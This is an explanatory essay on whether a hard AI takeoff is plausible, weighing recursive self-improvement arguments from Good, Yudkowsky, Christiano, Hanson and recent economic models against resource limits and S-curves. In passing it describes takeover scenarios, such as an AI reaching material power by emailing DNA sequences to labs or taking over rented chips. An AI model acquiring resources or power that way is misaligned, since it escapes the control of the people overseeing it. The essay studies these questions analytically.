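# Is a hard takeoff plausible, given limited resources and the many S-curves to be climbed?

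## What is a hard takeoff, and why would resources and S-curves prevent one?

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical rise of artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes to months, too fast for governments and other institutions to respond. The idea descends from an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that this machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it was docile enough to explain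 how people could control it. Quotations often omit this condition, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) reproduces the full sentence.

Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the last, or how long each round takes. Suppose the first round brings a gain of one unit, the next half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but the total gain never reaches two units. An explosion requires a further premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky examined the size of these returns in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which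 remains a standard defence of the hard takeoff.

The loop in Good's argument is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does part or all of the work of building better AI, which then does that work better. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) applies the term broadly, whether people still do nearly all the work or none of it, whether a system edits its own files or builds a new system from scratch, and whether the gains accelerate or quickly fade. AI might drive the loop by designing faster chips, making training more efficient so that the next model arrives sooner, or rewriting the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools. Each of these takes time, and Ord calls the time from one system to the improved successor that takes over the work the generation time.

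An intelligence explosion is the case in which progress keeps accelerating instead of levelling off. In a textbook, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates this with a hypothetical AI system that makes as much progress each day as OpenAI made between GPT-3 and GPT-4, two language models released almost three years apart. Capabilities might double in a month, then a week, then a day.

In a slow (or soft) takeoff, the opposite of a hard one, the same rise takes years or decades, and the world visibly changes along the way. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, gives two reasons a takeoff might be slow: the learning algorithms may need more computing power than the hardware can supply, or the AI may need real-world feedback, which arrives only in real time. Both reasons are early versions of the resource objection.

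The cutoffs between takeoff speeds are partly a matter of taste. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries, according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of competing usages. A moderate takeoff lasting a year or a few years would not count as hard, but it would be far faster than the Industrial Revolution, and an argument that rules out a takeoff of days or weeks may not rule out one of this length.

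### Fast, sudden, or one project alone

LessWrong describes a hard takeoff as fast, abrupt and local. A person can accept any one of these claims without accepting the others.

Takeoff speed is measured in calendar time, so a takeoff can be fast without any sudden jump in capability. An AI whose capability, on some measure, doubled steadily every week would be about a thousand times as capable after ten weeks.

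Progress is sudden when it breaks with the trend. Katja Grace, a researcher who has studied discontinuous progress in technology, measures a break by how many years of earlier progress it would have taken to produce the same gain. A technology that leapt twenty years ahead overnight and then stood still for a decade would have advanced suddenly without taking off. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may well be faster than a sharp one, because in a smooth takeoff people use AI to develop AI throughout, whereas a sharp one tends to mean that they did not seriously do so until near the end.

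Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagree about who would take off. Yudkowsky usually pictures a single project, which might turn a seven-day lead over its nearest rival into a very large one. Hanson does not expect any project, or small set of projects, to outstrip the rest of the world, though he has argued that machine intelligence could cut the doubling time of the world economy to months. Even a takeoff spread over many projects might not include people because, as Yudkowsky points out, improvements that AIs trade freely among themselves do not transfer to human brains.

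Strictly speaking, a takeoff only has to be fast to count as hard, and scarce resources and S-curves could slow it down. A shortage of chips slows progress whether there is one project or a thousand.

An AI could quickly pull far ahead of people in thinking while the world's factories, power stations and laboratories stayed as they were. Yudkowsky treats material power as a separate milestone, a "threshold of great material capability", which an AI passes once it can build advanced infrastructure quickly. In one of his scenarios the AI gets there by solving a problem in biochemistry and emailing DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which advertised a turnaround of seventy-two hours. Building a new kind of power station takes a great deal besides thinking, unlike proving a theorem. Thinking also depends on material resources, since it runs on chips made in factories, but an objection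 about steel and concrete applies much more to material power.

### How a technology levels off

An S-curve is growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens out at a ceiling. The efficiency of the ordinary light bulb, measured in lumens of light per watt of power, followed one. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that the electric filament bulb of 1883 gave 2.6 lumens per watt, according to Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*. Metal filaments then replaced carbon ones. Vaclav Smil's book *Numbers Don't Lie*, in an extract at Delancey Place (2023), gives 5.5 for osmium in 1898, 7 for tantalum after 1901, up to 10 for tungsten about a decade later, and a little over 15 after manufacturers began coiling the filament in 1934.

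Eighty years later, a typical 60-watt bulb still produced only 16 lumens per watt, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *LED bulb efficiency expected to continue improving as cost declines* (2014). The comparison is rough because Smil's last figure is for 100-watt lamps. The yearly gain was about 0.2 lumens per watt until 1898, 0.35 over the next dozen years or so, 0.2 again until 1934, and roughly 0.01 after that.

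The standard equation for such a curve, the logistic, is

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/M)

where A is the level the technology has reached, M is its ceiling and g is its early growth rate. While A is small beside M, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches M, the term shrinks to zero and growth stops. At one per cent of the ceiling, growth still runs at 99 per cent of the exponential pace, so somebody who measures only the early part of the curve will have great trouble telling where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

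Ord accepts that AI progress could easily follow an S-curve too, and that even a wildly accelerating rise might turn out to be the lower part of a larger one. A hard takeoff could still happen, because growth only has to go far enough before it stops, and a ceiling many factors of ten above the starting point would leave plenty of room for that.

Lighting also kept improving after the filament bulb. By 2014 compact fluorescent lamps gave about 67 lumens per watt and light-emitting diodes (LEDs) about 83. LEDs were still improving. The US Department of Energy has set a target of 266 lumens per watt for the LED package, the light source inside the lamp, while it classes the older lamp types as mature. A field can keep improving while each technology in it levels off, as long as someone finds the next technology in time.

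### The objection, and the short reply

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad, a sceptic, describes the idea of an AI singularity as accelerating growth in some quantity, here the intelligence of artificial agents, that produces a discontinuity in human history. Roughly, the objection from S-curves and limited resources grants that growth may accelerate for a while but denies that this will produce a discontinuity.

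Getting from human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI would probably take many inventions. Each would eventually level off, and many would depend on earlier ones. Such a series takes time, as Yudkowsky himself explains, because nobody could invent jet planes at the same time as internal combustion engines, or the transistor before somebody had discovered electricity. A step that must finish before the next can begin is a serial bottleneck, and extra workers do not shorten the sequence. Intel has not doubled its research staff to release new chips twice as fast, and Yudkowsky infers that the company expects its largest future gains to come from discoveries that have to wait for the present ones. In addition, *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that each further improvement will probably take more effort as AI advances, in which case the loop could converge, like the halving gains in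 the example above.

Climbing each S-curve also takes resources that intelligence alone cannot supply. Researchers can't be sure a new training method works until they run it on a large number of chips. Those chips need electricity and factories that must be built first, and some experiments cannot be sped up. Ord, who regards an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility, lists similar obstacles to making chips ever faster: keeping up the pace has required more and more labour and capital, manufacturers can bring out a new generation only so quickly, and physics sets a final limit.

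The objection is strongest when the S-curves must be climbed one after another and shortages slow each climb. If one round of improvement took ten months of thought and two months of waiting for chips and test results, an AI that thought infinitely fast would still need two months per round. Ten successive rounds would take twenty months. These numbers are invented, but in general, once thinking is fast enough, the waiting sets the pace, and every additional curve adds more waiting. Twenty months is far too long for a hard takeoff, but it is still only a sixth of the ten years that human researchers would have needed.

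One reply is that human researchers set the pace of past climbs, and AI would change who does the research. Yudkowsky argues that people have built on their discoveries since the invention of agriculture, but have never been able to use them to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better algorithms for thinking. An AI could do the equivalent of all three. On this view, the half-century between the bulb of 1883 and the coiled filament reflects the speed of human researchers, and the same progress might not have to take that long.

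Yudkowsky supports the reply by noting that most laboratories close overnight so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that research in most fields is limited by people rather than instruments. He grants that astronomers and particle physicists are exceptions, since they schedule every minute of their machines. His point about laboratory hours is a good one, but it doesn't show that a takeoff could take only days. A laboratory that goes from eight hours a day to twenty-four triples its experiments. After that, instruments are the constraint, unless the AI can learn more from each experiment or quickly get more instruments.

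### Weeks or years

The length of a takeoff matters because people need time to notice it and respond, however fast the machines think. Yudkowsky estimates that governments react within weeks or months and individuals within minutes or seconds. Bostrom expected that a takeoff lasting decades would give institutions time to react and let developers test each more powerful system before going on to the next. Ord adds that bigger jumps from one model to the next would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Such jumps would also make a lead of a few months over a rival worth much more.

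The expected speed of takeoff also affects how people should prepare. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a guide to a long exchange between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, says that if takeoff will be fast, the dangers will look no more obvious later than they do now, so the hard technical work cannot wait for a clearer warning. It adds that if takeoff will be slow, the world will look very different by the time it happens, and there is more to gain from building up governance and institutions.

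Governments may need longer than weeks or months to respond, at least outside an emergency. In 2007, the US passed an energy law that set efficiency standards for light bulbs, but the standards did not apply to the ordinary 60-watt bulb until the beginning of 2014. On that timetable, rules would arrive too late for a two-year takeoff as well as a two-week one. But two years would leave time to see what was happening and take emergency measures, such as halting a training run or shutting down a data centre, whereas two weeks might not.

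## What does "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" argue?

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is a 93-page report published in 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. It is about what Yudkowsky calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. Cognitive reinvestment means using gains in thinking ability to produce further gains. For example, an AI that has become a better programmer might rewrite its own algorithms, or earn money and rent more computers to run on. The return is the size of the new gain compared with the old one. The process sustains itself if each gain produces a bigger one, and dies out if each produces a smaller one, as with the halving gains that Good's argument doesn't rule out.

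### A reactor that doubled every two minutes

Yudkowsky introduces the question with the first man-made nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction. On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in stages. A uranium atom that splits gives off neutrons, which can split other atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. While k was below 1, the neutron count rose each time the team drew the rod out further, then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, before the team shut the reaction down.

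For this pile k was 1.0006. The reaction grew slowly enough to control because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons are "delayed", meaning they come from fission products that break down some time after the atom has split. The rest are "prompt" neutrons, which come out at once. Prompt neutrons alone gave a k of only 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow without waiting for the delayed ones. If prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

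At a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles about every 1,155 generations. An average generation in the actual pile therefore lasted about a tenth of a second, and in the prompt version it would have lasted less than a ten-thousandth of a second. k is the same in both cases, but the speed differs by a factor of 1,200. So k determines whether a reaction sustains itself, and the generation time determines how quickly it grows. An AI with k just above 1 could take off in a week or in a century, depending on how long each round of improvement takes.

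Yudkowsky uses uranium only as a simple process to start from, and does not claim that AI will behave like it. One difference is that a capable AI might look for a way around whatever is slowing it down, whereas bricks do not push a control rod back out. Another is that with a constant k above 1 and a constant generation time, the reaction grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. In an intelligence explosion the doubling time keeps shrinking, so either k has to rise or the generations have to get shorter. Yudkowsky thinks k could rise because better algorithms make extra hardware more useful, and extra hardware makes better algorithms more useful. If so, somebody might push an AI past the threshold just by running it on far more computers, as Fermi's team did with the reactor by adding bricks.

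### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

Yudkowsky describes three outcomes, each with an argument behind it.

In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Many problems in computer science have so many possible solutions that exponentially more computing power brings only linear improvement. If self-improvement worked the same way, an AI that put work w into improving itself would gain only log(w), and reinvesting that gain would bring the total to log(w + log(w)). If w is 1,000, reinvesting raises the total from 6.908 to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In this world engineers could build an artificial John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme human intelligence, but a million copies would achieve little more than one. The AIs would cost more than they were worth, and life would go on much as before.

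In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is slightly above 1. World economic output has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, driven by intelligent people who made discoveries and reinvested the proceeds. Perhaps nothing important changes when some of the thinkers are AIs. A single AI would be a small part of an economy of more than seven billion people, so most AI progress would come from the economy as a whole, and growth would speed up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. The doubling times Hanson forecast would bring unprecedented upheaval, but people would have some chance to react.

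In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the rounds are short. Yudkowsky considers this outcome the most likely. He argues that human evolution shows no sign of gains in intelligence becoming steeply harder, and that an AI, unlike a person, could use its intelligence to improve the machinery of its own thought.

### What a hard takeoff requires

Yudkowsky's version of a hard takeoff rests on four suppositions:

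- An AI can make major gains, not just minor ones, by doing better computer science than the people who built it.
- It can make large gains using the computing power it already has, or can rent or otherwise get hold of quickly, without new chip factories or any other long and unavoidable delay.
- It can go on reinvesting these gains until it is far better than people at solving problems.
- It can turn that advantage into great power in the physical world, starting from the technology that exists at the time.

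The one about chip factories matters most for speed. A new factory takes years, so gains that depend on it resemble delayed neutrons, and the takeoff could take years even with k above 1. Yudkowsky argues that an AI would avoid such investments while it had quicker ones. He compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in one year with one that returns 0.1 per cent in an hour. Reinvested every hour, the second grows about 6,300-fold in a year. An AI would therefore improve its code first, rent more computers next, and leave factories until last. This argument explains the order of the investments, but not how much the quick ones can achieve. If improving its code makes an AI ten times as capable and then stops helping, the AI still has to wait for factories.

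For the gains to continue that far, there must also be room for improvement above the human level. As evidence, Yudkowsky cites psychology experiments that have found many flaws in human thinking, and the fact that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He adds that there is no known reason why building a mind should suddenly get much harder just past the human level. This seems right, but we can't infer from it how long the improvement would take.

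Yudkowsky leaves open how long a takeoff would take. He writes that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence could be "months or years, or days or seconds". A takeoff of several years would fit his description of the process, but it would not count as hard.

### What human evolution can show

The main evidence for high returns comes from the fossil record. Natural selection took several million years to get from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, and less than two million more to get to modern humans. Yudkowsky argues that if each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first, not less time. He concedes that the three species are arbitrary markers and that nobody has measured how much intelligence grew in each interval. Still, he thinks the brain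 sizes, tools and traces of campfires suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress.

Brain growth is a further clue. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy, which could have gone to the immune system. Suppose a mutation allows the brain to do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and use the energy elsewhere. Instead, brains grew over millions of years, even as their algorithms, Yudkowsky believes, were also improving. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper, for example, people may buy so much more that they spend more on it in total. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. He also infers that big gains in intelligence do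 not always need exponentially more hardware, since a brain four times as large was enough. But he admits that we can learn very little from brain size about how large the returns were.

One could object that selection for intelligence grew stronger as hominids came to compete more by their wits. A million late years may then contain much more of it than a million early ones, so steady progress over time could hide falling returns on each unit of selection. Yudkowsky accepts that the pressure rose, perhaps by a lot, but thinks that genetics limits how far the returns can have fallen. A mutation that raises the expected number of offspring by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of size N this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. Among 100,000 individuals, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading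 and takes 768 generations to do so, while one with a 0.3 per cent advantage has a 0.6 per cent chance and takes nearly 7,700. If improvements to the brain had become much less valuable, evolution would therefore have slowed drastically. He allows one exception, which is that if everyone wanted the cleverest mate, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought many more offspring. An AI working on a technical problem wouldn't benefit from this effect.

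There is also a selection effect, because intelligence may have evolved on very few planets, and only those planets have anyone to ask how hard it was. Yudkowsky replies with Hanson's result that if a planet got through several very unlikely steps, those steps should be spread fairly evenly over its history. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans are a short part of that history, so they are unlikely to include such a step.

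To get from evolution to AI, Yudkowsky "folds in" the curve, which means that the mind being improved now does the improving. This can be written down in a simple form. Let W be all the work done so far on improving the mind, and let intelligence be

I = aWᵖ

where a is a constant and p measures how well the work pays. Natural selection adds to W from outside, at a roughly steady rate, so if p is 1 intelligence grows in a straight line. A self-improving AI adds to W at a rate that depends on its own intelligence:

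dW/dt = bI = abWᵖ

If p is 1, growth is now exponential. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before and, in theory, growth reaches infinity in a finite time. If p is below 1, the AI still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Yudkowsky reads the fossils as showing steady or slightly accelerating progress, which would put p at about 1 or a little above. The safer reading is 1, because he allows that rising selection pressure might explain the acceleration. A p of 1 is enough for sustained exponential growth but not for an explosion. The doubling time also depends on b, the speed at which an AI of a given intelligence can do useful research, and fossils provide no information about b. So the evidence from evolution counts against a fizzle much more than it supports a takeoff in weeks.

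Yudkowsky expects the curve for engineers to be lower than the curve for evolution, because engineers can imagine a complete design and aim for it. Natural selection has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, since half a wheel is of little use to an animal. He would be astonished if engineers needed eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach the human level. This is a reasonable guess about the stretch just below human ability, but a hard takeoff happens above that level, where natural selection has left no record.

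### Christiano's reply

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives a different explanation of why humans pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees. Natural selection favored chimpanzees that were good at surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, which has only a little to do with making technology, doing science or passing on culture. So there may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology but went unused for millions of years because they brought no advantage in the forest. Once selection began to favor these skills, progress was quick. AI companies, by contrast, want their systems to be useful from the beginning, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow more smoothly.

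*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a later debate between the two, compares the chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. When the chief executive hires salespeople, sales go from almost nothing to millions. A company that had cared about profit all along would struggle to have such a sudden success.

In that debate Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are of little use because they are not general. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else, and no animal could evolve a separate instinct for each. Human brains evolved to chip hand axes and outwit other humans, but they turned out to be able to learn all of these fields. He granted that the curve should look "at least somewhat different" when developers are aiming for generality.

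Christiano's argument weakens the case for a sudden jump more than the case for high returns. If a few simple changes to a chimpanzee's brain were enough, then improving a brain was easy, as Yudkowsky believes. But it may have been easy only because natural selection had left simple improvements unmade for so long. AI companies have been looking for such improvements for years and have presumably found many, so their returns could be lower. As a commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* pointed out, there probably were simple changes, and the crux is whether human developers would overlook similar ones in AI. They might if they don't know where to look, but they are unlikely to overlook an improvement worth a great deal of money for long.

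*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* agrees with Christiano that the comparison with chimpanzees shouldn't carry much weight. Christiano still put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Another weakness of Yudkowsky's account of brain growth is that it assumes better algorithms explain most of the difference between humans and other apes. According to *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a post that looks for newer evidence on the questions Yudkowsky raised, there is now more support for the view that larger brains explain most of it. If so, brain growth is weaker evidence of what better algorithms can do.

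### Bottleneck or breakthrough

Yudkowsky predicts from the folded-in curve that a mind trying to improve itself without outside help will either get stuck, because it is not clever enough to find worthwhile improvements, or break through into a fast intelligence explosion. Some minds in between should make slow and steady progress, but he thinks this range could be narrow, and any mind within it would be moving towards the explosion. He noted in 2013 that every AI at the time was stuck.

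Christiano answered that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it becomes very good at it. The evidence so far favours Christiano. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff first wrote all their code themselves, then used chatbots for short snippets, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article on Anthropic's figures, reports that the company's model Claude writes 80 per cent of its code, up from less than 5 per cent before the release of its coding agent. Such a system is neither stuck nor improving itself explosively, and AI has now spent a few years in the range between the two, which Yudkowsky expected to be narrow.

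However, his prediction was about minds without outside help, and Anthropic's researchers help Claude a great deal. Similarly, if a reactor pile with k below 1 has a steady source of neutrons beside it, the neutron count settles at 1/(1 − k) times what the source alone would give. Suppose that human researchers are the source, and that each improvement they make allows AI to find k further improvements, each of which leads to k more. AI then multiplies total progress by two at a k of 0.5, by ten at 0.9, and by a hundred at 0.99. Research would get much faster as k rose towards 1, but it would still stop if the human researchers stopped working.

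This makes it hard to tell from the speed of progress alone how close an explosion is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with its own model. It defines a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research with the rate at which research gets harder. Improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, for instance because the researchers are very productive, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

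For the same reason, the absence of an explosion so far is only weak evidence against one. A commenter on *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* argued that it is still some evidence, because a model that predicts steady exponential growth fits what we have seen better than a model that allowed either steady growth or a takeoff by now. This is correct as probability theory, but the size of the update depends on how likely a takeoff by now was under the second model, and Yudkowsky had refused to name even a decade.

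Yudkowsky guesses that Good's ultraintelligent machine would be sufficient to start the process, but far more capable than necessary. Natural selection can't write a paper on computer science, yet it produced humans by trying out something like 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. An AI could make up for limited intelligence by searching through many more designs than a human engineer could. It could also use each improvement immediately in the next search, whereas *Homo erectus* couldn't redesign its own genes.

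The top of his range is a "fast parallel von Neumann", an AI that thinks like the mathematician but explores computer science further than all previous designers. He reasons that if this AI could not build something better than itself, people couldn't either. His median guess is well below this level, but well above an improved compiler (a program that translates and tidies up other programs) or an improved genetic algorithm, which searches by mutation and selection. He says the estimate rests mostly on ignorance. Coding agents that write whole files are far beyond any compiler and have not set off an explosion, so part of his range now looks too low.

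### Many minds, big minds, fast minds, better minds

Suppose someone has a fixed amount of computing power and wants to get as much thinking out of it as possible. They could run more minds, larger minds, faster minds or better-designed minds. Yudkowsky ranks the options:

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

Quantity comes last because extra people can't do much to speed up steps that must happen in sequence. A fast processor can also imitate several slow ones working in parallel, but the reverse isn't always possible. Size matters because ten small, poorly connected processors do no better than one large processor on any problem, and do worse on many. Quality comes first because no number of chimpanzees could do the intellectual work of a human.

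The effect of quality is easier to measure in computer chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, performed 11.8 billion calculations a second and had a rating of about 2,700 on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion calculations a second. Better software made it much stronger with about a fifth of the computing power.

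Yudkowsky cites a 1999 chess game as evidence that the number of minds working on a problem matters little. Kasparov played over the internet against "The World", a team of more than fifty thousand people. About five thousand of them voted on a typical move, with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won after four months and sixty-two moves, although Yudkowsky estimates that the voters had about 10¹⁸ connections between nerve cells and Kasparov had 10¹⁴. Yudkowsky later added a correction saying that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions during the game, while the team could not read his thoughts, and that this weakens the evidence "substantially". The game also shows that having more people helps somewhat, since the team played far better than its best members could have alone.

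Even with a fair game, the ranking would apply less to AIs than to people. Yudkowsky explains that groups of humans work inefficiently because they have to communicate through speech and train every newcomer from scratch. A thousand copies of one AI would all start with the same skills, and might be able to pass whole trains of thought to each other. So quantity could matter much more for AI than the chess game suggests. That would help a takeoff, because making copies is the easiest way to use rented computers.

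Hanson's forecasts focused on the quantity of minds, specifically many copies of human minds, and Yudkowsky thought this made them too low. Their deeper disagreement was about method. Hanson preferred to extend measured trends, while Yudkowsky preferred to ask what had caused the trends and whether AI would change that cause.

### An open problem

Yudkowsky did not think his arguments settled the matter, and the last part of his report is a research proposal. He wanted each side of the debate to express its position as explicit curves relating investment to results, and to say which curves history has already ruled out. Someone who expects a fizzle, for example, would have to say how much more brain each gain in intelligence should have required, and then explain why a human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Researchers would then combine the rival positions in a single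 framework and tabulate which assumptions lead to which outcomes. The most ambitious step would be to assign probabilities to all the plausible curves, update them on the historical evidence, and calculate how likely an explosion is.

He expected modest results even from that. A good model might settle a handful of yes-or-no questions, but he pointed out that economists still argue about inflation despite having many formal models. He did not expect a model to show when an intelligence explosion would happen. He also doubted that anyone would find strong evidence on how much clever researchers contribute compared with a thousand times the computing power, or on what warning signs would appear just before an AI took off. Among the questions he left open was how steep the curve of self-improvement is near the human level, which is a large part of what we would need to know to predict whether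 a takeoff would last weeks or years. He acknowledged his own bias, saying that if a trustworthy model ruled out an explosion, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it.

When Yudkowsky announced the report on LessWrong, he hoped that economists would take up the problem. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, written nearly a decade later, still described his report as probably the best writeup on the subject, though limited to evidence from evolution and general computer science because modern machine learning was in its infancy when he wrote it.

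In 2026 nine economists came close to doing what he had asked for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets out a series of models and derives from each the condition for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. The condition depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent. Full automation of AI research does not guarantee that the condition holds, because each improvement could still lead to a smaller one.

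Two of the economists discussed the results in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI. They call their elasticity estimates very loose and a first draft. The most uncertain estimate is how much an increase in AI capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, which is close to Yudkowsky's original question. They list several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. But they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they "cannot rule out" a long and rapid acceleration. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes experts' continuing disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence.

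### Algorithms and hardware

Yudkowsky's clearest misjudgement was about hardware. He expected AI to depend mostly on algorithms, and thought it pointless to predict its arrival from the growth of computing power, since the value of hardware changes every time the algorithms improve. Researchers have since found scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more computing power and data. According to *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, these laws have stayed nearly the same across many orders of magnitude, at least for language models. OpenAI got from GPT-2 to GPT-3 largely by making the model about a hundred times larger. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky still expected the decisive advance to come from a new discovery rather than a bigger GPT-3. The agents that now write most of Anthropic's code are also large language models, though they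 came from years of work on algorithms as well as more computing power.

He had not ruled this out. One way he thought a takeoff might begin was for "somebody with money" to apply an unprecedented amount of computing power to algorithms that scaled tolerably well. But he treated this as a side possibility, and it has turned out to be the main way AI has advanced.

The same post argues from scaling laws that k is below 1. These are power laws with strongly diminishing returns, so each further step in performance takes far more computing power than the last. If a model's error were inversely proportional to the tenth root of the computing power, halving the error would take about a thousand times as much. This is good evidence that nobody will get a rapid takeoff just by making existing models larger. It is weaker evidence about k as a whole, because a scaling law describes what more hardware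 does for a given type of algorithm, and Yudkowsky's explosion comes from changing the algorithm. Scaling laws also describe prediction error, and a small reduction in error might make a large difference to a model's ability to do research. The regularity of the laws does suggest that returns will not jump abruptly near the human level, contrary to Yudkowsky's bottleneck-or-breakthrough picture.

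What his mistake means for a hard takeoff depends on why hardware has mattered so much. If researchers need huge numbers of chips to discover and test better algorithms, an AI doing their job would need them too, which casts doubt on the supposition that it can manage without new factories. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace computing power in AI research, and got conflicting answers from two versions of their model. On the other hand, the world now has far more chips for an AI to rent or take over than it had in 2013. Yudkowsky also pointed out that an AI with poor algorithms and a vast amount of hardware has more to gain from better algorithms than one that was efficient from the start.

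## Does the history of growth point to a gradual acceleration?

Robin Hanson thinks the history of economic growth is the best guide to the effects of AI. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that few developments in history could match its impact. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

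Although Hanson rejected that scenario, he still expected machine intelligence to transform the world economy within a few years of the first visible change.

### Growth modes

Hanson divides history into a few long periods, which he calls growth modes. In each, something doubled at a roughly constant rate: first the size of the largest animal brains, then the number of people, and more recently economic output. The doubling time of brains given below comes from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), where he estimated it from fossils. The other figures come from *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum.

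| Mode | Doubling time | Number of doublings | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 16 | – |
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 9 | about 140-fold |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 | about 60-fold |

Each shift took less time than a single doubling under the old growth mode. Farming and industry also spread by imitation, so the first farmers and the first factory owners did not end up with everything. Hanson expects the next shift to spread the same way.

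Hanson attributes the steady growth within each mode to the number of parts in an economy. A tractor has thousands of parts, and even a spectacular improvement to one of them makes the tractor only a little better. Most improvements are small and come from the people who build and use things, not from research laboratories. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so it should improve the most smoothly. Between 1950 and 2003, he notes, no single technology had much effect on world growth, despite enormous technical change.

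The surprising part of his view is how fast the next mode would be. In 1998 Hanson fitted two models to 54 estimates of world output, the earliest for two million years ago. The one he preferred gave a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which past speed-up one expects to see again. The other gave anything from 18 days to four years. In 2008 he forecast a week to a month. (Speeding up a 15-year doubling time by 60 to 250 times actually gives three weeks to three months. His range makes more sense if one starts from the 1998 paper's estimate that industry, once it fully dominates, doubles output every six years or so.)

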